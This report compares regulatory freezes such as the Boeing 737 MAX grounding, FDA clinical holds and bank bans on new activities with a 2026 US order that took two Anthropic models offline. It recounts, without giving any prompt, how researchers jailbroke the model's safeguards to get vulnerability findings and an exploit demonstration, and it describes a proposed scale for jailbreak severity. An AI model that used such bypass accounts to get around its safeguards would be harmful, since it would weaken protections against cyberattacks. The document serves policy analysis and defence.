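# Orders forbidding the release of new AI models, compared with aircraft groundings, clinical holds and bank bans on new activities

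## What a freeze on release is, and the cases compared

A freeze is a binding order that bars a product or activity from starting, continuing or expanding until the regulator lifts it. Regulators of aircraft, medicines and banks have used freezes for decades. Governments have recently begun to consider them for artificial intelligence. Such an order would forbid a company to release a new model, or to keep offering one, until the company has fixed a dangerous defect. The United States came close to this in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two models that had been available for three days.

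The word "binding" matters because regulators also give a good deal of advice. Under US drug rules, in a section next to *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) in the Code of Federal Regulations, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) advice to a company on trial design is "solely advisory" unless it comes with a hold order. Much of what governments and AI companies have agreed so far is weaker still. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House pledge on independent audits and internal controls, but a company that broke it would not be defying an order. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the pledge as part of a self-regulatory approach.

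### Models, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The threshold rises as models improve, and lawmakers have defined it differently. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models on record. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 leaves the director of the National Security Agency to set the threshold with the help of a classified test of models' cyber capabilities.

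Release means making a model available to users outside the developer. Many companies keep their strongest models on their own servers and let users send requests over the internet. Others publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic switched off its hosted models within hours of the June order, but nobody can recall weights that others have already downloaded. A freeze on published weights therefore does little unless it comes before the release.

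Release can also come in stages. A developer may use a model in-house, then open it to a few partners, and only later offer it to the public. A regulator has to decide which of these steps an order forbids.

Safeguards are measures that keep a model from helping with dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several layers. The company trains the model to decline some requests, reviews past use for patterns of misuse, and runs classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block a reply when a request or an answer looks harmful. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours.

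Anthropic says that probably no model can be made fully resistant to jailbreaks. The company has an obvious interest in that view. If it is right, an order that lasts until a model has no jailbreaks would never end, so the regulator would have to specify how serious a jailbreak must be to keep a model off the market.

### The four cases

On 13 March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, which meant that aircraft of this type were forbidden to fly. The second of two fatal crashes within five months had happened three days earlier. On 18 November 2020 the FAA issued the order that made it possible for the aircraft to return to service.

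A clinical hold is an FDA order that delays a proposed drug trial or suspends a running one. Rules dating from 1987 give the FDA standing power to issue holds, and it does so repeatedly. Before testing a drug in people, the trial's sponsor files an investigational new drug application (IND). FDA's *IND Application Procedures* explains that a hold may cover all or some of the trials under that application.

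US bank regulators have had a comparable standing power since 1991. It depends on a bank's capital, which is roughly the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors do. Under a scheme in the U.S. Code called prompt corrective action, restrictions tighten as capital falls below each of several fixed levels, and a bank below any required minimum may not enter a new line of business without its regulator's approval.

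Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and the company shut both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and general access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### Fines, recalls and other neighbouring measures

A freeze stops a product whether or not anyone has broken a rule, whereas a fine punishes a breach and leaves the product on sale. The FAA accused no airline of a breach when it grounded the MAX. But a freeze still relies heavily on fines for enforcement. Under the grounding order, FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), a small business that flew a MAX anyway risked a penalty of up to $13,333 for each flight, and an airline could lose its operating certificate.

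Recalls are harder to distinguish from freezes. Under the EU AI Act, recalling an AI system means getting it back from those who use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. Withdrawing a system means keeping it from reaching the market while it is still in the supply chain. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* lists restricting, withdrawing and recalling a general-purpose model as measures that the European Commission may request from its provider. The difference between a recall and a freeze is clear with physical goods. In 2019 the airlines kept their grounded aircraft and parked them. But the developer of a hosted model can cut off new customers and existing users in a single step. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic protested against "recalling a commercial model" over a narrow potential jailbreak. "Recall" fits, but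 so does "freeze", because the order stopped the models only while the government kept it in force.

Another kind of restriction limits who may use a product. Anthropic had voluntarily limited Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. In late June 2026, OpenAI restricted the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the US government's request, with officials approving each one, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). The June order against Anthropic was formally a limit of this kind too, since it covered only foreign nationals. But the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the order worked as a freeze for everyone.

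A halt to development goes further than a freeze on release, because it stops the work inside the company. A freeze meant to last until a defect is fixed has to allow the repair work. In 2019 the FAA explicitly let operators apply for special permits for test flights and repairs, and for experimental certificates to support approval of design changes. But the June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warned that covering such staff might shut out some of the researchers needed to solve the problem. The distinction between release and development doesn't fit clinical holds well, because testing in people is itself a stage of drug development. A sponsor under a hold can return to laboratory or animal studies, but the central part of its development programme has stopped.

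### Two legal defaults

Before any freeze, the law already determines whether a product may go on sale if the regulator does nothing. Either it may be sold unless someone stops it, or it needs the regulator's approval first.

Aircraft types and medicines fall under the stricter default. The FAA must certify a new airliner's design before it can carry passengers, and the FDA must approve a new drug before a company can market it. Clinical trials are a partial exception, because a trial may begin 30 days after the sponsor files an investigational new drug application (IND) unless the FDA has imposed a hold.

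By default, developers may release most AI models without government approval. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The same section says it must not be read as authorising a mandatory licence or clearance for the development or release of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out the resulting gap, which is that major developers can decline to take part. Most bank activities are also allowed by default, and the ban on new lines of business in prompt corrective action applies only to banks whose capital has fallen too low.

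The American position on AI is less settled in practice than the text of the executive order suggests. The White House finalised its testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, treats the arrangement as effectively a licensing system. An analyst quoted by 高 similarly thinks a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a risk to national security. Such pressure may work as well as a statute while it lasts, but a developer that ignored it would not be breaking a licensing law. In mid-September, an explicit power to block unsafe models was only a proposal under negotiation in the Senate, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

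What a freeze must accomplish depends on whether products need approval before release. If they do, a regulator can keep a doubtful product off the market by not approving it. It needs a freeze only for products it has already approved, and by then it has the maker's test results and a published standard for judging the defect. Without an approval requirement, an official who wants to stop a product must find a legal power to do so, obtain evidence that the developer had no duty to supply, and often act after the launch, when customers already depend on the product.

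There may also be no agreed measure of what counts as a defect. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already tests frontier models before release under agreements with the major developers. Hoefer notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) that no published standard links the findings of such tests to particular restrictions.

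Where the default is permissive, a freeze can temporarily put a single company or product under the stricter default. Prompt corrective action does this openly. A bank short of capital can usually enter a new line of business only if the regulator has accepted its plan for rebuilding capital, the bank is carrying out that plan, and the regulator finds that the new business would further it. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic probably had the same effect. The government has not published the letter's legal basis, but Rozenshtein thinks it was most likely an is-informed letter, which notifies one company that a given export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking.

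| Case | Default before the freeze | What the freeze changes |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–2020 | Forbidden until approved; the FAA had approved the type | Suspends a permission already in use |
| Clinical holds, rules from 1987 | No sale before approval; a trial may start after a filing and a 30-day wait | Keeps a trial from starting, or interrupts it |
| Bans on new bank activities, law from 1991 | Mostly allowed unless stopped | Makes new business depend on approval |
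| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Allowed unless stopped | Cuts off a product three days after launch |

### Five questions for every case

This report compares the cases on who may order the freeze, on what evidence, exactly what the freeze stops, what ends it, and who can review it.

Officials of different ranks can order a freeze, and some freezes take effect without an official's decision. The acting head of the FAA signed the MAX order. At the FDA, the director of the division reviewing the drug typically issues a clinical hold. For a bank short of capital, the statute itself imposes the ban on new business, and officials decide only whether to make an exception.

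The evidence for a freeze need not amount to proof. In March 2019 the FAA had found "some similarities" between the two crashes, enough to justify looking into a shared cause. The FDA can hold a trial simply because the application contains too little information to judge the risk. For AI models, regulators must first settle what the evidence should show. Hoefer distinguishes a narrower test, whether a model materially adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools, from a broader one, whether the model has a dangerous capability at all. The narrower test excludes models that merely match their rivals, but applying it requires up-to-date knowledge of every comparable system in the world. The broader test is much easier to apply and could cover nearly every frontier model.

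A freeze may stop only new activity, or existing use as well. Banks short of capital lose the right to start new lines of business but normally keep the old ones, although the regulator can order them to end an activity it considers too risky. A clinical hold on a running trial bars new patients, and those already taking the drug are expected to stop unless the FDA allows them to continue for their own safety. The FAA let MAX aircraft already in the air finish their flights. Anthropic's customers had no such grace period because the June order took effect immediately.

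When a freeze ends may depend on an official's judgement, a deadline or a numerical threshold. The FAA promised to lift its grounding order once the emergency no longer required it, but set no date. The FDA gives itself 30 days to rule on a clinical hold after the sponsor has responded to all the faults the agency listed. A bank can end the ban on new activities by raising its capital back above the minimum.

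A court or the agency itself can review an order. Anyone with a substantial interest in the MAX grounding had 60 days to petition a federal appeals court. A drug sponsor can ask the FDA to reconsider a hold through the agency's ombudsman and dispute procedures. Either route is of limited use to a company that does not know the reasons for the order. The FDA must explain a hold in writing within 30 days, but Anthropic says the letter it received on 12 June contained no specific details of the government's concern.

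## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, which has the stronger safeguards, to the public. It released Mythos 5 only to the partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

US officials were already uneasy about this line of models. In April Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from general release because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*, the government approved 111 partner organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Before Fable 5 came out, the National Security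 Agency was pressing for emergency export controls. Anthropic was also in a court fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

Yet nobody in government stopped the launch. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic says the company told officials the launch date several times and none objected. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company claims that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Both statements come from Anthropic's side, and no law required such an approval. If the sources are right, officials changed their minds because of something they learned after the launch.

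### Amazon's report and the shutdown

The new information came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Its researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past the safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. Then, on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. People familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

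Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said that on a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and would not say what the threat was.

The next day, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who used to lead White House work on AI, posted the fullest version of the government's side on X (summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that it "reluctantly" imposed the control after he refused.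 Sacks said he believed this after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is second-hand. But *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior White House officials gave Politico a similar account, calling the controls a last resort after hours of requests.

These versions conflict less than their tone suggests. Amodei argued on the phone that the bypass was narrow, and Fable 5 was still online when the formal order arrived. They disagree about whether Anthropic had enough time and information to do anything else. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the report as an isolated finding. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered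 export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) also blamed the company's conduct. Officials seem to have been judging Anthropic's reaction as well as the jailbreak.

The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

### What the letter required

Lutnick required Anthropic to apply for a licence before it gave either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the main passage. The requirement would last "until further notice". Lutnick explained how to apply and threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. He expressly included deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States that the law treats as exports to that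 person's country. The requirement therefore applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in California as well as to customers in Paris.

The text, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, confirmed Rozenshtein's view that it was an is-informed letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the choice of legal provisions odd. Lutnick cited a rule on exports for military-intelligence use by certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but his restrictions applied to nationals of every country. He also cited a provision on emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. Lawyers also disagree about whether using a model over the internet is an export. The company Legion LegalTech sued over the order on 23 June.

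The order required an export licence for two models already on the market, and was not a statutory ban on releasing them. It still allowed Anthropic to serve US citizens and lawful permanent residents, and it required nothing of other developers.

But Anthropic could not tell which of its users those were. The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order, points out that people sign up with little more than an email address. Virtual private networks easily disguise a user's location, and even an accurate location would not identify a foreign engineer in San Francisco. Many people also reached the models through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned the law firm's business readers that the restriction could extend to any internal tool or automated agent that passed requests from foreign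 staff to the models. Anthropic would have had to sort hundreds of millions of users by nationality, immediately and under threat of prosecution. Instead, it switched both models off for everyone worldwide. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that the full shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

Lutnick's letter named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. Customers could switch back to them, although Greenberg Traurig advised checking contracts and validation procedures first. This option limited the practical damage, because nobody outside the partner programme had used the new model for more than three days. The political damage abroad was greater. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. Nolan reports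 that French politicians argued that a country that depends on others for its technology can be unplugged overnight.

### Two accounts of the evidence

The first argument for the government is that Anthropic itself considered the model too dangerous for the public without safeguards, so Fable 5 was fit for general release only as long as the safeguards worked. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if people could easily get past them, the model could pose a security risk large enough to prompt government intervention in any other technology. Sacks described the jailbreak as giving access to a working cyberweapon and found it hard to see how that could not be serious. An administration official told Axios that other developers' models did not raise the same concern because they had not reached the level of Mythos.

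According to a Semafor source cited by Tom's Hardware, the White House acted partly on a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Semafor could not establish what evidence supported the suspicion. Anthropic replied that the White House never mentioned Chinese access when the two discussed the jailbreak. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk of use by foreign military intelligence but did not explain which uses the models made possible.

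Anthropic's case depends on a comparison with other models. On the day of the order, the company described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and wrote that other public models could find them without any bypass. It later reported that in fuller tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. It also reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an exploit. The company concluded that the technique had exposed nothing specific to Mythos. In its view, Amazon's researchers had got into a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks anyway so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

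Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and came to a similar view. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes the behaviour as ordinary defensive work and calls the order misguided. She argues that any attempt to remove the behaviour would make the model worse at protecting software. She got the report from Anthropic, which is a reason for some caution. But she also sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee and spent years renegotiating an international export-control agreement whose wording had accidentally covered defensive security work. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), the administration responded by portraying her as a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on whether she read the report correctly.

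Much of the dispute depends on Hoefer's distinction between what a model adds to existing tools and what it can do at all. Anthropic's tests address the added risk, and indicate that an attacker would have gained little from the particular answers Amazon obtained. They can't rule out that a variation on the technique would have reached the more dangerous abilities behind the safeguards. The government would have needed to demonstrate such an attack to show this, and it has not publicly done so. Two weeks after the order, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) still described the severity of the flaw as contested.

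The finding itself looks minor on the public evidence. But most of that evidence comes from Anthropic or from someone Anthropic showed the report to, and the government may have had information it kept secret.

### From partial permission to full return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce Department officials the next day. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were insisting on safeguards nobody could bypass, which many AI security specialists consider impossible with current techniques. By Thursday, Politico reported progress on a deal that included a joint method for judging how dangerous future jailbreaks were. If these reports were accurate, the government had moved within days from demanding a perfect safeguard to discussing how to judge the severity of flaws.

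The department first relaxed the order on Friday 26 June, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The permission covered more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the terms, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. By approving whole institutions, the department avoided the need to check each user's nationality. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could choose who used it.

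For Fable 5, Anthropic had to change the safeguards, so it trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier works over 99% of the time against the reported technique, but that figure gives little indication of how Fable 5 would stand up to a different one. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The change also causes more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris later complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that hinder people defending their systems while the underlying bugs remain.

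CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". If that verdict covers the old safeguards, it is hard to reconcile with the department's decision of 12 June. Outsiders have little evidence to check the verdict against. Earlier in June, officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety.

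On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he attributed the decision to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that the models would end up with the wrong users. According to DW, his letter to Anthropic said the company had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity.

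Anthropic published a longer and more specific list of commitments the same day. It promised to give government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to assign staff to work with them. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, set aside computing power for government testing and research, and help develop a voluntary standard for the industry.

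Fable 5 returned worldwide on Wednesday 1 July. Mythos 5 was available again to the approved US organisations, but Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its other partners in the US and abroad. Although the company no longer needed a licence to give those partners access, it evidently still wanted officials' agreement.

In the letter, which Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman quote for Reuters, Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic fails to keep its commitments. On 26 June he had similarly reserved the right to change the list of approved partners at any time. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the possibility of another shutdown is a lasting business risk for a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

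### Conditions known in advance

Before 12 June, nobody had published rules on which jailbreaks would lead to an export control or how a company could get one lifted. In his letter, Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence but gave no end date, only "until further notice".

A day later, Sacks posted the nearest thing to a published condition for lifting the order. He wrote that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". This told the company what to work on, but not how reliable the patch had to be. Sacks was also an adviser giving his understanding on social media, while Lutnick held the power to lift the order. Newspapers reported a demand for safeguards that could never fail, a very different standard that, unlike patching the jailbreak, Anthropic could not achieve.

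On 18 June four members of Congress asked Lutnick, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), what criteria he would use to rescind the requirement, restore public access or grant a licence. They also asked how long each decision would take and who in the administration would make it.

The rest became public only as the restrictions came off. On 26 June Lutnick mentioned a commitment to work on "protocols and standards" but did not elaborate. The classifier's success rate, CAISI's opinion and the full list of commitments appeared on 30 June. Neither side described 99% as the minimum required, so another developer cannot tell whether 95% would have been enough. Some of the commitments also went well beyond the defect that had prompted the order. Cooperation on future models, for example, does not repair Fable 5, and a company reading Sacks's post on 13 June would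 not have guessed that it was a condition for lifting the restrictions.

### A proposed scale for jailbreak severity

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Without one, developers don't know which reports to deal with first, and governments don't know when to step in. The company began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

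| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, already do the same | The jailbreak could significantly speed up the work of experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | It works only for narrow targets | The same technique works for many targets or methods of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works with a single prompt, or on the first or second try |
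| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets from a jailbreak, and ease of weaponisation and discoverability describe how soon it could cause harm. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the resulting Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4.

If Anthropic's comparison tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on capability gain, since weaker models could do the same. The scale therefore builds in the reasoning that Anthropic used against the order. That reasoning is sound in one respect, because blocking one model achieves little if attackers can turn to another. But as public tools improve, the same jailbreak will score lower on capability gain, even though an attacker could do just as much damage with it. A regulator concerned with the total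 danger would also want a fixed reference point.

The draft also doesn't specify when a government should act. Anthropic proposes to use the scores to decide how quickly to make its own response. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems, it would start preliminary measures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. No score triggers a suspension of the model. An agency could adopt the four criteria and set its own threshold for a freeze, but it would have to decide how to combine the criteria and whether to rely on scores assigned by the company whose model it might freeze.

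### Criticism of the process and the replies

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported the government having the power to stop a model, provided that a statute laid down a fair and open procedure and that decisions rested on technical evidence. It objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence and no written details. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours closer scrutiny of AI, took a similar position in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. He accepted that export restrictions on frontier models may sometimes be justified but wanted clear rules and consistent standards. He also questioned whether the administration's hostility to Anthropic had influenced the decision.

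The four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of the people who carried them out. They also asked whether the department had tested rival models against the same standard, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem before the order. They requested a reply by 26 June, which turned out to be the day of the partial permission.

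They also asked about consultation within government. At a House hearing reported by S&P Global (2026) in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, confirmed that the order had gone through no interagency review and said that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval. This answers only part of the question, because Lutnick had also relied on the law on emerging technologies. The House members understood that law to require interagency work and public notice before the department identifies a technology for control.

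Kessler denied that Jassy had brought about the order. He told the committee that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. CAISI's unpublished findings are therefore central to judging the order, since they could show what the department knew on 12 June and what had changed by the end of the month.

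More than 80 security professionals had signed an open letter against the order by Sunday 14 June, and nearly 150 had by Tuesday. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who organised the letter, told Axios that the order set a precedent against American models doing defensive research. The signatories feared that developers would remove abilities that defenders rely on, while attackers kept using foreign models. Most of them had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence of how much defenders valued the models than of how serious the bypass was. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, worried that developers would become less open with the government about their models.

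Critics also suspected that the government had singled Anthropic out. R Street noted that no similar control applied to GPT-5.5, although the same technique reportedly worked on it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as vindicating the Pentagon's break with the company. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the earlier disputes. His denial has some support, since the warning came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, and later in June OpenAI also held back the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

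The best argument for the government is that it had to act quickly. On 12 June it had a report of a way to bypass the safeguards on a model that hundreds of millions of people could use, and the developer did not intend to withdraw the model. If the danger was real, waiting for several departments to confer would have given attackers days or weeks. A mistaken freeze on a hosted model, by contrast, is fairly easy to reverse. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the day after the controls ended. The Commerce Department's spokesman, Benno Kass, stressed how fast the government had worked to resolve the matter, in "just two weeks".

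Urgency can justify sending the letter on a Friday evening without consultation. It is a weaker reason for leaving Anthropic to work out the conditions for lifting the order over the next two weeks, when officials were meeting the company almost every day. Anthropic received no written reasons, but a drug company could also wait longer than 18 days for a full explanation, because the FDA has 30 days to explain a clinical hold in writing. The FDA's deadline is published, though, while the Commerce Department had no deadline for answering Anthropic.

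## The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

The Commerce Department froze Fable 5 about a day after the White House heard of the jailbreak. The FAA took far longer to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. It knew about the aircraft's defect for four months but let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing worked on a repair. It grounded the MAX only after a second crash, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

### A flaw in the flight-control software

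The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward. In a few unusual manoeuvres, such as flying so slowly that the wing is close to losing lift, these engines make the control column feel lighter than FAA rules allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) becomes too steep, MCAS tilts the small wing at the tail (the horizontal stabiliser) to push the nose down.

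In *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the FAA (2020) explained that MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, so a single faulty reading could set it off in normal flight. It moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full command took about nine seconds. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel. When they let go, MCAS reset, and if the sensor reading was still high, it pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command added a fixed amount, however far the stabiliser had already moved. After several commands, pulling back on the column could no longer hold the nose up.

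A crew could stop this with cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's motor. But the pilots first had to work out what was happening, and Boeing had left MCAS out of their operating manual. The plane also had an alert for when the two sensors disagreed, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A repairer had miscalibrated one of the aircraft's sensors, and nobody had noticed. The same fault had set off MCAS on the previous flight, but that crew used the cutout switches and landed safely. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

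### The decision to keep flying after the first crash

Within days of the Lion Air crash, on 7 November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a legally binding rule that sets out what operators must do for an aircraft type to fly. The directive let the 737 MAX keep flying with its hardware and software unchanged, but required crews to follow a revised procedure if the stabiliser began moving on its own. The FAA regarded the directive as a stopgap and told Boeing to correct the software.

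Officials took some comfort from the Lion Air crew that had landed safely. They concluded that an average crew with no knowledge of the problem could diagnose the failure and handle it with existing procedures.

On 3 December, FAA staff estimated that if the fleet kept flying and Boeing never fixed the software, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths, even with the emergency directive in force. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the committee's Democratic staff, reports that the FAA staff expected the fleet to reach 4,800 aircraft with a lifetime of 30 years. They also assumed that 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS activated by mistake. A proper response meant reacting within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could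 Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019).

An FAA review board in Seattle considered the estimate on 11 December, and the MAX kept flying. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019. Boeing had told American Airlines' pilots in late November that a fix might take about six weeks. In February 2019, FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes, which brought the fleet to 387.

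It is unclear how many senior officials knew of the estimate. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told committee staff that he was not familiar with its details, and the agency declined to say who had known about it at the time. Bahrami confirmed that the FAA had decided the software changes could wait. He defended the decision by saying that the cockpit is designed with pilots as part of the system.

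### Three days in March 2019

The second crash immediately raised the question of whether both crashes had the same cause. On 11 March the FAA told foreign regulators that outside reports were noting similarities to the Lion Air crash, but that it had no data from which to draw conclusions.

By 12 March, authorities in China, Australia, Singapore, Britain, France and Germany had already grounded the aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suspended flights from 19:00 UTC that day, treating the lack of a known cause as a reason to stop flying. Its emergency directive, *Suspension of Flight Operations* (2019), cites a fatal accident whose exact causes investigators were still examining. A companion order, EASA's *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019), also stopped foreign airlines from flying the MAX into, within or out of the EU.

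About three hours after the European suspension took effect, Daniel Elwell, the acting head of the FAA, said the agency's review of the available data provided ["no basis to order grounding the aircraft"]. He added that no foreign regulator had supplied data that would justify grounding it.

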